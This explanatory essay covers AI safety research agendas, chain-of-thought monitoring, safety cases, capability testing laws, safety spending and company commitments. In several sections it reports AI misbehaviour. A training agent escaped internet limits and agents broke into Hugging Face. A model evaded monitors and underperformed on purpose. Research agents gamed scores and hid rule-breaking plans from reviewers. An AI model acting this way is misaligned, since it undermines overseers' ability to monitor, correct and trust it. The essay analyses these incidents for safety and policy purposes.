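A decade later, all five have appeared in real AI systems, though some only inside the companies that build them. Models often exploit flaws in how developers score them during training. Chatbots that flatter users and confirm their harmful beliefs probably show a related failure, since a user's approval is an imperfect measure of whether the answer helped. Bengio and colleagues report that chatbots have been involved in suicides among vulnerable people, sometimes after supporting their harmful plans.

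Side effects have become more serious now that AI systems take actions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes tests for unauthorised transactions and lost data, and reports that the company's GPT-6 Astra model caused such damage significantly less often than its predecessor. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), changed conditions caused problems in July, when employees using a model built for long tasks encountered new kinds of failure that earlier tests had not captured. The company paused access while it wrote better tests.

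Exploration is mainly a danger during training. In September an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, and the company paused training of its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) now commits it to training frontier models without live internet access, which removes a hazard before the models explore. For oversight, developers increasingly use AI to check other AI because people cannot read everything their models produce. Bengio and colleagues point out that people may then struggle to understand the checking system too.

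This is a good record for a list from 2016, and it counts against the view that early safety researchers are bound to study the wrong things. Ten years later, though, nobody has solved any of the problems on the list. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also does not cover deliberate misuse, which has since become one of the field's main concerns.

### What competitors agreed on in Singapore

By 2025 the field had dozens of overlapping agendas, some written by companies. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) combines many of these agendas. More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed it at a conference on 26 April 2025. They included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, researchers from Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and staff from several governments' AI safety institutes. They contributed as individuals,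 so their agreement did not bind their employers.

The contributors sorted the research into three areas. Risk assessment means finding out how likely and severe a harm is. Development means deciding what a system should do, building it to do that, and checking the result, so it includes the 2015 questions about verification and validity. Control means watching a system once it is in use and stepping in when it misbehaves. The areas overlap, since a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons can be seen as part of the product, which makes it development, or as a safeguard outside the model, which makes it control.

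Risk assessment is the research area that has grown most since 2016. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", published that year, was mostly about making systems behave as intended. The Singapore Consensus also calls for better ways to check whether they do. These include more precise and repeatable measurements, which would allow narrower safety margins, and secure facilities where outsiders could test a model thoroughly without being able to steal it.

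Competitors can share much of this work, as Boeing and Airbus share safety information, because sharing it doesn't help a rival win customers. For example, a company could show a rival how to test for biological-weapons knowledge. The contributors named risk evaluations, risk-management standards and some methods of verification as suitable for cooperation.

The argument is weaker for research on making agents reliable, because reliable agents are also easier to sell. The first developer to stop outsiders from hijacking its agents with hidden instructions might reasonably prefer to keep the method to itself, even though sharing it would make everyone safer.

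In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues added a fourth area, societal resilience, because a year of growing misuse had shown that prevention was not enough. Resilience research prepares society for the misuse that prevention fails to stop. It includes screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that a person who got dangerous instructions from a model would still struggle to obtain the materials. It also includes repairing software faster, now that AI has raised the number of real vulnerabilities people find in some critical programs by more than 1,000%.

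Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are 3 to 12 months behind the best closed models. A company can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, but not an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded. Users can also often remove an open-weight model's safeguards. The 2026 agenda gives high priority to filtering dangerous material out of training data because this is currently the hardest safeguard to remove. The meeting that produced the agenda also produced a companion report on agents, whose ten principles include giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure that people can interrupt it.

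Both editions are more useful as overviews of the field than as lists of experiments. For example, the 2026 edition includes a sensible request for clear red lines on loss of control, but leaves the hard part, deciding where the lines go, to whoever takes it up. This is unsurprising, since the many contributors came from rival companies and countries.

### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Researchers from rival companies had already written a much narrower paper on one item in the 2026 agenda. Many of the best language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argued that developers should use this text to watch for bad intentions and take care not to lose it. The paper has authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Amazon and the UK's AI Security Institute,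 and Geoffrey Hinton endorsed it.

Their argument depends on how these models work. A model produces text a small piece at a time and can do only a limited number of calculations in sequence for each piece. For longer reasoning, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as most people need paper to multiply two large numbers. So on a hard enough task, some of the reasoning has to appear in the text. People can usually understand this text because models are trained on human writing. When models cheat in training or follow a malicious instruction from a website, their written reasoning often shows it explicitly.

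On easier tasks, a model tends to write out its reasoning but doesn't need to. This is less reassuring than if it had to, because the tendency could disappear. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model's reasoning may look harmless when the model is not, and they recommend monitoring only as one layer of protection among several.

"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" warns that ordinary decisions by developers could end the opportunity to monitor models by reading their written reasoning. If a developer rewards a model only for correct answers, its reasoning may gradually drift from readable English. If the developer rewards reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to produce it even when it has little to do with how the model reaches its answers. New designs might also let models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

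The paper meets all three conditions for an agenda because it names a failure, explains why it matters and proposes measurements. It recommends that developers build tests of readability, publish the results with each new model, and consider them when deciding what to train and release. If readability falls during training, for instance, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) soon supplied two inexpensive measures. Legibility is whether a reader can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains all the steps needed to reach the answer. Any capable language model can grade both.

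In September 2026, OpenAI reported that monitoring had become less effective. GPT-6 Astra had more control over what it wrote in its reasoning than its predecessor, and was less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI told it to avoid the company's monitors in tests, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI stressed that the test conditions were artificial and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than its predecessor overall. Both findings may well be true, but less effective monitoring makes it harder to check that Astra breaks fewer restrictions. If a model reveals less in its reasoning, its developer has to rely more on its visible behaviour, and good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model might detect that it is being monitored.

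Several safety experts were also alarmed that OpenAI had built Astra with looped transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers more than once. According to Fortune (2026), they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote the 2025 paper, urged Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

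Gizmodo pointed out that Pachocki was also a co-author of the paper. The paper never asked anyone to promise that reasoning would stay readable, since according to the paper such a promise might rule out better safety methods. It recommended that developers weigh readability against other considerations and publish what they found. OpenAI published its findings and released the model, which the recommendations allowed. Researchers from competing companies agreed on the recommendations partly because they left each company free to make that kind of release.

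### Safety cases

OpenAI concluded that developers need ways of checking alignment besides reading a model's reasoning. A safety case, the structured argument that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wanted developers to write, is one way to combine different kinds of evidence. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) outlines how to produce one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about safety cases for AI as nascent.

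A safety case differs from a list of test results because its writers must explain how the results support the conclusion. Four claims that Apollo Research is checking at OpenAI, to complement the company's own safety cases, give a good idea of how this works. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces them. They concern subversion, meaning a model secretly working against its developer's intentions:

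1. Training did not encourage subversion.
2. Demanding tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
4. If a model did attempt it, its reasoning would give it away.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. Suppose a model has made 20 attempts and a monitor has a fixed chance of catching each one. If that chance is 90%, the monitor will almost certainly catch at least one attempt. If it is only 10%, the monitor has about a 12% chance (0.9^20) of missing all 20, and the developer might then sincerely report that nothing had happened. A fall in readability therefore weakens the claim about past behaviour as well as the claim about detection, and readers could easily miss that connection in a table of separate test scores.

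In September OpenAI published its view of how to make a safety case before training a new model. By November it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance from one stage to the next. The timing matters because a model can do damage while it is still in training. During a test in July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A safety case written for release would have come too late to prevent this.

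A case written before training can't draw on tests of the model, because the model doesn't exist yet. It has to rest on the behaviour of earlier models and the strength of the precautions. OpenAI says it relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, when it is less sure of a model's alignment, and more on alignment once the model has wider access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the isolated system.

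OpenAI adds that several layers of protection reduce its dependence on any one of them. This is true, but the layers help less if they fail for the same reasons. If the isolation fails one time in 20 and the monitor misses one attempt in ten, the chance that both fail is 1 in 200, provided the two failures are unrelated. But a model clever enough to get out of its isolated system is probably also better than average at getting past the monitor, which makes the real chance higher. A good safety case should defend the assumption that the layers are independent, and a critical reader should examine that assumption first.

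The company also chooses its own evidence, despite its financial interest in the result. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi thought OpenAI's proposal would be far better than current practice if the company carried it out in full, but was not sure it would be enough.

### How one kind of test became a legal duty

Tests for dangerous capabilities have made it into law more than most items on these agendas. They check whether a model makes it easier to cause serious harm. In an uplift study, researchers might ask one group of novices to plan a difficult biological procedure using only the internet and another group to do it with the model's help. Suppose 10% of the first group and 30% of the second succeed. The model's uplift is then 20 percentage points. A developer can decide in advance how much uplift is too much.

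In 2023 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, turned this idea into a proposal for company policy, similar to the "if-then" commitments that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues wanted. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* dates the first such policy to September 2023, and METR later counted twelve.

OpenAI's policy is an example of a company acting on a research idea. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or impossible to undo. Three areas qualified: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. Under the *Preparedness Framework* itself, OpenAI will not release a model that reaches High until the company has sufficiently reduced the risk, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even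 during development. Astra was the first model to reach Critical, because it can find and exploit unknown security flaws without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI placed some worrying behaviours, including deliberately doing badly on tests and undermining safeguards, in a separate research category because they did not yet meet its criteria, one of which was that a risk be measurable. This requirement is understandable, since a threshold is useless if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. But it also means that a company may hold off on firm rules for the dangers that researchers understand least. More research on measurement would make it possible for the rules to cover those dangers.

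California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's AI Act brought safety commitments into law. The EU act's code of practice shows developers how they can comply. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses the risks that both laws cover. It applies to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models it uses only internally, if they might evade human oversight.

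In that document, published in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) listed cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control among the risks it assesses. It included manipulation even though it had moved persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework a year earlier, to handle it through other policies such as limits on political campaigning. Loss of control is broader than any risk the company had been ready to set thresholds for. So the laws went beyond the company's policy by making it assess risks that it had moved elsewhere or had not yet learned to measure well.

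The developer still chooses most of the tests and thresholds, so its duty is to test and explain, not to pass. OpenAI's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) has since gone further, calling on Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. Nobody could have written such rules in 2015, because the tests didn't exist.

### What a law could require today

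Russell and colleagues suggested several criteria for judging an AI policy, including whether anyone can verify compliance and whether the authorities can enforce the policy. A speed limit does well on both because the law sets a number, and any two police officers with working devices will measure the same speed.

A law requiring developers to "be aligned" would give them no numerical limit to meet and no device to install. It would also have to specify whose intentions count when a user and the developer want different things. An inspector could not rely on checking the system against its specification, because the specification itself may be wrong, as with the robot vacuum cleaner.

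The law could still cover alignment by imposing a general duty of care. Many countries punish careless driving as well as speeding, and courts decide what counts as careless by asking what a competent driver would have done. A legislature could likewise require developers to take reasonable care over alignment. Courts would find this harder to judge than driving, which judges and juries understand fairly well, because experts still disagree about what competent alignment work is and the methods change every year. For now, such a duty would mostly matter in lawsuits after something had gone wrong.

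Several agenda items are ready for more definite rules. A law could require tests of whether AI models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, reports of serious incidents, and screening of DNA orders. It could also require developers to filter child sexual abuse material out of their training data. Bengio and colleagues consider the science in that area comparatively mature and say the main obstacle is getting developers to adopt common standards, so the need for more research is not a good reason to delay a filtering requirement.

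Other items are not ready to be required by law. Nobody has a general measure of side effects that works outside simple simulations, or a reliable way to make an open-weight model forget something dangerous so that users cannot teach it again. If a law required either now, developers could not comply, and dishonest ones would claim that they had.

A developer required to pass a test for dangerous capabilities wants a low score, and it can get one by making little effort to draw out what the model can do. A statute would have to specify who runs the test and how much effort they must make. Bengio and colleagues want evaluation reports to document these details, along with the exact version of the system and what counted as success. A low score may still mislead a diligent tester, and it is weaker evidence than it once was, because OpenAI found in adversarial tests that Astra could deliberately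 underperform without being detected.

Korbak and colleagues recommended that developers measure how readable their models' reasoning is and publish the results, and a law could sensibly require this. But a legal minimum score would probably backfire. If a company could not sell a model whose reasoning scored below 80 out of 100, it would be tempted to train the model to write reasoning that scored 80, and the text would then become a less trustworthy record of how the model reached its answers.

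A regulator assesses a safety case by reading the whole argument and deciding whether it is convincing, rather than by applying fixed pass marks. This suits a fast-changing technology better, but the regulator needs staff who are skilled enough to find weak steps in the argument. Buhl and colleagues think safety cases could be useful both to companies regulating themselves and to governments, although more needs to happen before they can inform many decisions. Regulators would also need some agreement on what counts as good evidence, because otherwise two competent regulators could read the same safety case and reach opposite conclusions. OpenAI has proposed international standards that would include shared definitions of high-quality evidence, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

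## How much safety research is actually done

In October 2023, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues called for one-third of AI research budgets to go to safety research. A joint statement by Chinese and Western scientists made the same demand. Companies have promised the White House that they will advance safety research, but they did not name an amount.

The 2023 paper describes a third as comparable to what companies spend on making AI more capable, so the figure was probably a round number meant to express rough parity. It estimates that 1–3% of AI publications were about safety, so safety's share would have had to grow at least elevenfold to reach a third.

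### OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI had made a more specific pledge in July 2023. Over the next four years, it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

A pledge worded like OpenAI's can become trivial without being broken, because it covers only the computing power a company has "to date." *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's spending on computing power doubled about every six months from mid-2025 to mid-2026. A company whose computing power grows that fast has four times as much after a year, so 20% of what it started with is 5% of its total after one year and 1.25% after two.

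Superalignment, the team that was supposed to use the computing power, lasted about a year. OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024, according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI disbands another safety team, head advisor for 'AGI Readiness' resigns*. The pledge still had three years to run. Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote on leaving that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The pledge did not include a yearly amount or a promise to report progress, so outsiders have had to rely on former employees' accounts to judge whether OpenAI kept it.

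OpenAI reorganised its other safety teams too. In October 2024 it broke up the team that advised it on readiness for artificial general intelligence. Miles Brundage, who had led that team, wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading laboratory was ready. The Preparedness team, which handled catastrophic risks, lost one leader in July 2024 and another in 2025. By then OpenAI had spread the team's work across several groups, according to a spokesperson cited in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*.

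This does not prove that OpenAI does less safety research than it used to. The company reassigned members of the readiness team, and safety engineers who work alongside product developers may prevent more harm than those in a separate department, though they are much harder to count.

### The figures that exist

The estimate of 1–3% of publications is now three years old. Even when it was new, it was a rough guide to effort, because it counts a student's short paper as much as a study that used a million dollars' worth of computing power, and it leaves out the safety work that companies never publish.

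The closest available proxy for company spending on safety comes from Anthropic. Gan reports that safety took about 6% of the company's research computing power in one week of 2026. He also reports, from the company's accounts, that serving paying customers took at most 27–38% of its computing spending. If all the rest went on research, safety received about 4% of total computing spending. One week of data is weak evidence for any conclusion. The figure also leaves out salaries, so it may understate safety's share of the budget if safety researchers use less computing power per person than their colleagues.

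Even 4% is a lot of money. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). If that week was typical, safety's share was about $360 million.

Outside grants for safety research are tiny compared with what AI companies spend. Anthropic spends about $2 million an hour on computing, so the $7 million that the Future of Life Institute awarded in 2015 would have covered three and a half hours. The UK's AI Security Institute opened a fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million, which would have covered about ten hours. A company can therefore devote far less than a third of its resources to safety and still spend much more on it than the public programmes meant to provide an independent view, and the company decides which questions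 its money goes to.

### Six per cent or fifty

Suppose a laboratory employs 1,000 researchers. Of these, 60 study alignment, 140 build safeguards for its products, 300 train models to follow instructions, and 500 work on making models more capable. Its safety share is 6% if only the alignment researchers count, 20% if the people building safeguards count as well, and 50% if the instruction trainers do too. The laboratory meets the one-third demand only under the broadest of these definitions.

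The broadest count has some justification. A model that follows instructions is doing what its user intends, which is a large part of what alignment means. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues also had a broad range of work in mind, including robustness, reducing bias and defences against misuse.

But the laboratory would train its models to follow instructions even if it cared nothing about safety, because few people would pay for a model that ignored them. The demand for a third is meant to get companies to do more than they otherwise would, so most of those 300 people should not count towards it. The safeguards are harder to classify. A filter that stops a chatbot from embarrassing its maker is ordinary product work, while one that stops it from explaining how to culture a pathogen protects people who will never be customers. An accurate figure would have to divide the 140 between these two kinds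 of work, and a company reporting on itself would have an incentive to overstate the safety share.

### Safety scores that mostly measure ability

Results can cause similar confusion. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use "safetywashing" to mean presenting improvements in AI's general abilities as progress on safety. Their paper, *Safetywashing*, examines how often benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models, make this possible.

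They combined each of 26 chat models' results on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible, which was about 71%. They then ranked the models by capability and by their scores on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. Identical rankings would give 100%, and exactly opposite ones −100%. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 on safety, the correlation is 80%.

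In every row below, a higher score on the benchmark means a safer model.

| Benchmark | Safety property | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests that users disguise | −31% |
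| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the answer a user wants | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make weapons | −88% |

Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low. The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so TruthfulQA tracked general ability more closely than many tests of general ability track each other. About half of the safety benchmarks tracked general ability closely. A developer could raise its scores on them by training a bigger model, and then advertise the result as progress on safety.

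The negative figures are more worrying because, in this sample, more capable models tended to flatter users more and to contain more knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. A company that reports only its TruthfulQA score could therefore appear to be making its models safer while they become more dangerous in other ways.

Better measurement can sometimes separate improvements in safety from improvements in ability. For example, a well-calibrated model is correct on 70% of the questions where it reports 70% confidence. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also rewards accuracy, and it had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy across language models. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 20%. Researchers can use this second measure to show that they have improved calibration rather than just accuracy.

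The main reply is that many useful safety methods also improve the product. If a hospital's chatbot stops inventing drug doses, patients are safer and the hospital is more likely to renew its contract. The fix should still count as safety work even though it also makes money. A correlation across different models is also weak evidence about whether a particular method works. Researchers can test that by applying the method to one model and comparing the results before and after. Ren and colleagues accept that this comparison is possible, but they say researchers have tended to abandon such controls once a benchmark becomes popular.

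The reply is a good reason to do the work but a poor one to count it towards a third, since a developer that sells to hospitals has to fix the doses anyway. Ren and colleagues do go too far in concluding that alignment theory is counterproductive. Their results show that popular alignment benchmarks mostly measure ability. This could mean that alignment is not a distinct problem, or just as easily that the benchmarks are bad at detecting it.

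### Research by machines

All these measures assume that people do the research. In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) tested how much of it AI agents could do. The study, partly from Anthropic, covered ten alignment failures, including deception, flattery, jailbreaks and reward hacking.

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the existing research and proposed ways to train a small model to behave better. They could train it for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agents then shared what they had learned and tried again, repeating this for up to 48 hours. Chen and colleagues kept one benchmark for each failure hidden from the agents and rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following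 instructions. The agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks.

They also asked 28 people with experience of safety research for ideas on seven of the failures, allowing up to eight hours for an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The agents could see a score and revise their method, while the people could not revise an idea after submitting it. The agents' winning method was also the best of roughly 150 noisy results, so some of its lead was luck. Researchers at leading companies, with more time and resources, might have done better than these 28.

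A more ambitious trial used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version had an alignment score of 65%. The released model scored 72% after all of Anthropic's own alignment training.

The paper acknowledges several limits to its results. The agents had benchmarks to aim at, but many of the hardest problems have none. The benchmarks only approximate how a model behaves when people use it, and nobody tested whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The methods may also have damaged abilities that the study did not measure.

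The agents also cheated sometimes. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly because an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In some cases, an agent disguised a rule-breaking plan to get it past a reviewer. None of these methods was among the reported winners, but Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

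*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a danger that remains even if the agents are honest. Much alignment research involves judgements that are hard to check, so agents could make systematic mistakes that neither they nor their supervisors notice. The developer would then be confident that it had aligned a model when it had not. Large amounts of automated research could make this worse if they increased the developer's confidence but not its accuracy.

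Spending is a poor measure of effort on problems with good benchmarks, because AI agents can research them cheaply. An agent in the study cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human researcher. A company could cut its wage bill for this kind of work by 90%, spend the rest on agents, and get nearly four times as many hours, although it would also have to pay for the experiments. Its safety budget would then look much smaller, even though it was producing more research.

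But agents make capability research cheaper too, and both kinds of research compete for the same chips. Safety's share of computing power is therefore still informative when salaries and headcounts are not, because it shows how a company chooses to use a scarce resource. Even an equal share might not be enough for safety research to keep pace with capability research. Chen and colleagues expect harder alignment failures to appear only in tasks that last for days, which makes experiments slow, whereas feedback on capability is easier to get.

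Giving safety research a larger share of computing power may not produce proportionally more knowledge. In Gan's economic model of an AI laboratory, half of what the laboratory learns about safety comes from work that needs no dedicated computing power, such as studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of computing power. Raising that share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by about a fifth, and raising it from 5% to a third does so by about 80%. Gan assumed these relationships rather than measuring them, but diminishing returns of some kind are plausible.

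The effect of giving safety research more computing power also depends on where the laboratory takes it from. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety researchers longer to prepare for each new level of ability but also exposes people to the risks of the existing level for longer, whereas if customers get less computing power instead, models become more capable on the same schedule. A company could meet a target for safety's share of computing power either way, so the share alone is not enough to tell whether it has slowed down.

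### Doing the research inside a company

Because much of the money and computing power is inside companies, a lot depends on whether safety researchers there can do their jobs properly. OpenAI raised doubts about whether they can when it dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, the three researchers who went public in October 2026. Korbak and Balesni were lead authors on the 2025 paper urging developers to keep models' reasoning readable. Two of the three had helped investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

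Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, which examined the incident from outside. In posts reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but gave him no details and nothing in writing. He said that "talking to METR was my job." He believed OpenAI really fired him because he had spent months warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking its intellectual property. He denied leaking any.

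OpenAI gave a different account in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026). The company accused the three of breaking its policies on sensitive information and of a breach of trust that went beyond what their public letter described. It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also agreed with much of what the letter asked for. It said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors, and it accepted that keeping models monitorable requires a commitment from the whole industry, including OpenAI.

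Both accounts link the dismissals to how the researchers handled information, but they disagree about whether the researchers did anything wrong and whether OpenAI was really punishing them for something else. OpenAI has an ordinary reason for withholding the details, since employers usually keep such matters private. But the researchers say it has not told them the details either.

The dismissals could harm research whichever account is right. An OpenAI employee who works with METR now knows that a colleague with the same duties lost his job, and may not know which conversation caused it. That employee's safest course is to tell METR less. OpenAI could reduce this problem without discussing the three cases, by publishing a rule on what its researchers may share with outside evaluators and naming someone to decide doubtful cases.

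## Promises AI companies have made to governments, and whether they kept them

An AI company that tells a government it takes safety seriously has promised almost nothing, because no one could ever show that it had failed. If the company instead promises to test a particular model for specified risks and publish the results by a set date, the government can check on that date whether it kept its promise.

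The promise about the pipe has a named act, a date, evidence and someone who checks. A company's promise to a government needs the same four things before anyone can say the company kept it. If the promise doesn't name an act, almost anything the company does will count, and if it has no date, a company that has done nothing can say it is still working on it. Outsiders need evidence because they cannot see inside the company, and unless someone has the job of examining that evidence, a broken promise may go unnoticed for years.

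AI companies made major sets of promises to governments in 2023, 2024 and 2026. None of these sets had all four elements when the companies signed.

### The eight commitments of July 2023

In July 2023 the Biden White House secured commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024. According to the text that OpenAI published, the companies would:

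1. have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find flaws, which is called red-teaming;
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect the weights of unreleased models, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy;
4. reward outsiders who report weaknesses;
5. help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example through watermarks;
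6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fall short and how people should use them;
7. prioritise research on risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The companies promised safety research twice. In their commitment on red-teaming, they mentioned research on robustness against misuse and on interpretability (working out how a model reaches its decisions). In their commitment on risks to society, they promised "generally" to advance AI safety research. Neither commitment included an amount or a date.

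In the July text, commitments that mentioned particular models covered only models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4. A company a year behind the leaders could therefore sign and have very few obligations for the models it was selling. In September the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model, which largely fixed this problem.

The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force. They did not specify whose regulations would count, and nobody is responsible for deciding. California and the European Union now require frontier developers to do some of the same things, so a company could argue that part of its promise has lapsed. A critic could answer that the companies made the promise to the federal government, and that Congress has not replaced it with a law.

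These promises were weak by the four-part test. A few were specific, such as rewarding people who report flaws, but others were as vague as "empowering trust and safety teams". The companies set no dates. They promised regular public evidence only in their reports on new models, and the White House did not arrange for anyone to check the rest.

### How sixteen companies scored

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and two colleagues, 2025) checked whether 16 companies had kept the eight commitments. It divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the text the companies had agreed to, for a total of 480 decisions.

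A company got a point if it had published enough evidence by 31 December 2024 to show that it had done what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outsiders' analyses did not count. Two of the researchers scored all 480 items separately and agreed on 363, or 75.6%. This is reasonable but not excellent, since two people tossing coins would agree about half the time. Wang and colleagues blame the disagreements mainly on the wording of the commitments. All four researchers discussed the disputed items until they reached an answer.

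The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came top with 83.3%, or 25 points out of 30, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The averages for the eight commitments varied even more:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Identifying AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
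| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Helping with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting weaknesses | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% |

The paper is inconsistent about the last figure, which is 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. Palantir, which sells data analysis software, accounts for the difference. The text lists it among the companies that scored zero on protecting weights, but the table of scores gives it full marks. The average is 16.7% if Palantir scored zero and 22.9% if it scored 100%, and the commitment ranks last either way.

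A company that scored zero on protecting weights may still protect them. Google got no point for its cybersecurity practices because the researchers found no published information about how it secures the weights of its Gemini models. Google has a commercial reason to guard those weights and a fairly good security reason not to explain how, and it never promised to publish this information. Still, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each documented enough to get two of the three points for protecting weights, so companies can evidently disclose something without helping thieves.

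Other zeros reflect a strict standard. Microsoft, IBM and Cohere had all published results from safety tests, but got no point for reporting them because the tests did not cover dangers such as biological weapons. A zero may mean that a company did nothing, did too little to satisfy the scorers, or did not disclose what it did.

The 92% for identifying AI-generated content is too high, because companies whose main models produce no sound or images got all four points automatically. Inflection, which makes a chatbot, got four of its 11 points this way. The eight companies that do produce sound or images averaged about 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment.

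The 34% score for rewarding people who report weaknesses is probably too harsh. The companies had promised either to set up new reward programmes or to include AI in their existing ones. Wang and colleagues scored these as two separate indicators, so Google and Meta got half marks for extending their existing programmes. If either is enough, eight of the 16 companies kept this promise in full.

### Whether the promises changed anything

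The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that signed in September. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier AI safety, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for everyone else. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers scored higher because their ordinary business already fitted the commitments more closely, rather than because early commitment or membership made them behave better.

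This study scored only companies that signed, and only once, so it can't show whether the promises had any effect. To find that out, researchers would need some idea of what the companies would have done without the promises. For example, they could have scored the same companies in 2022 or compared them with similar companies that did not sign.

Some of the evidence in the study predates the promises. Meta got a point for supporting research on society's greatest challenges because of a climate partnership with Carnegie Mellon University, and another for supporting education because of a free course it built with Georgia Tech. The sources for both date from 2022.

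Self-interest explains some of the other points. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which helps sell them. None got the point for helping citizens understand AI, which is useful to the public but does much less for sales.

### How "advance AI safety research" was scored

On the promise to advance safety research, 12 of the 16 companies passed. The exceptions were Adobe, Inflection, Palantir and Stability AI.

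The companies that passed had done very different amounts of safety research. Google regularly publishes and funds safety research. Apple had published several papers. Amazon had shared tools for testing models and blocking harmful content, and Cohere had a grant programme and allowed outsiders to stress-test its systems. Each got one point, the maximum, so a pass means only that a company did some safety research and told people about it.

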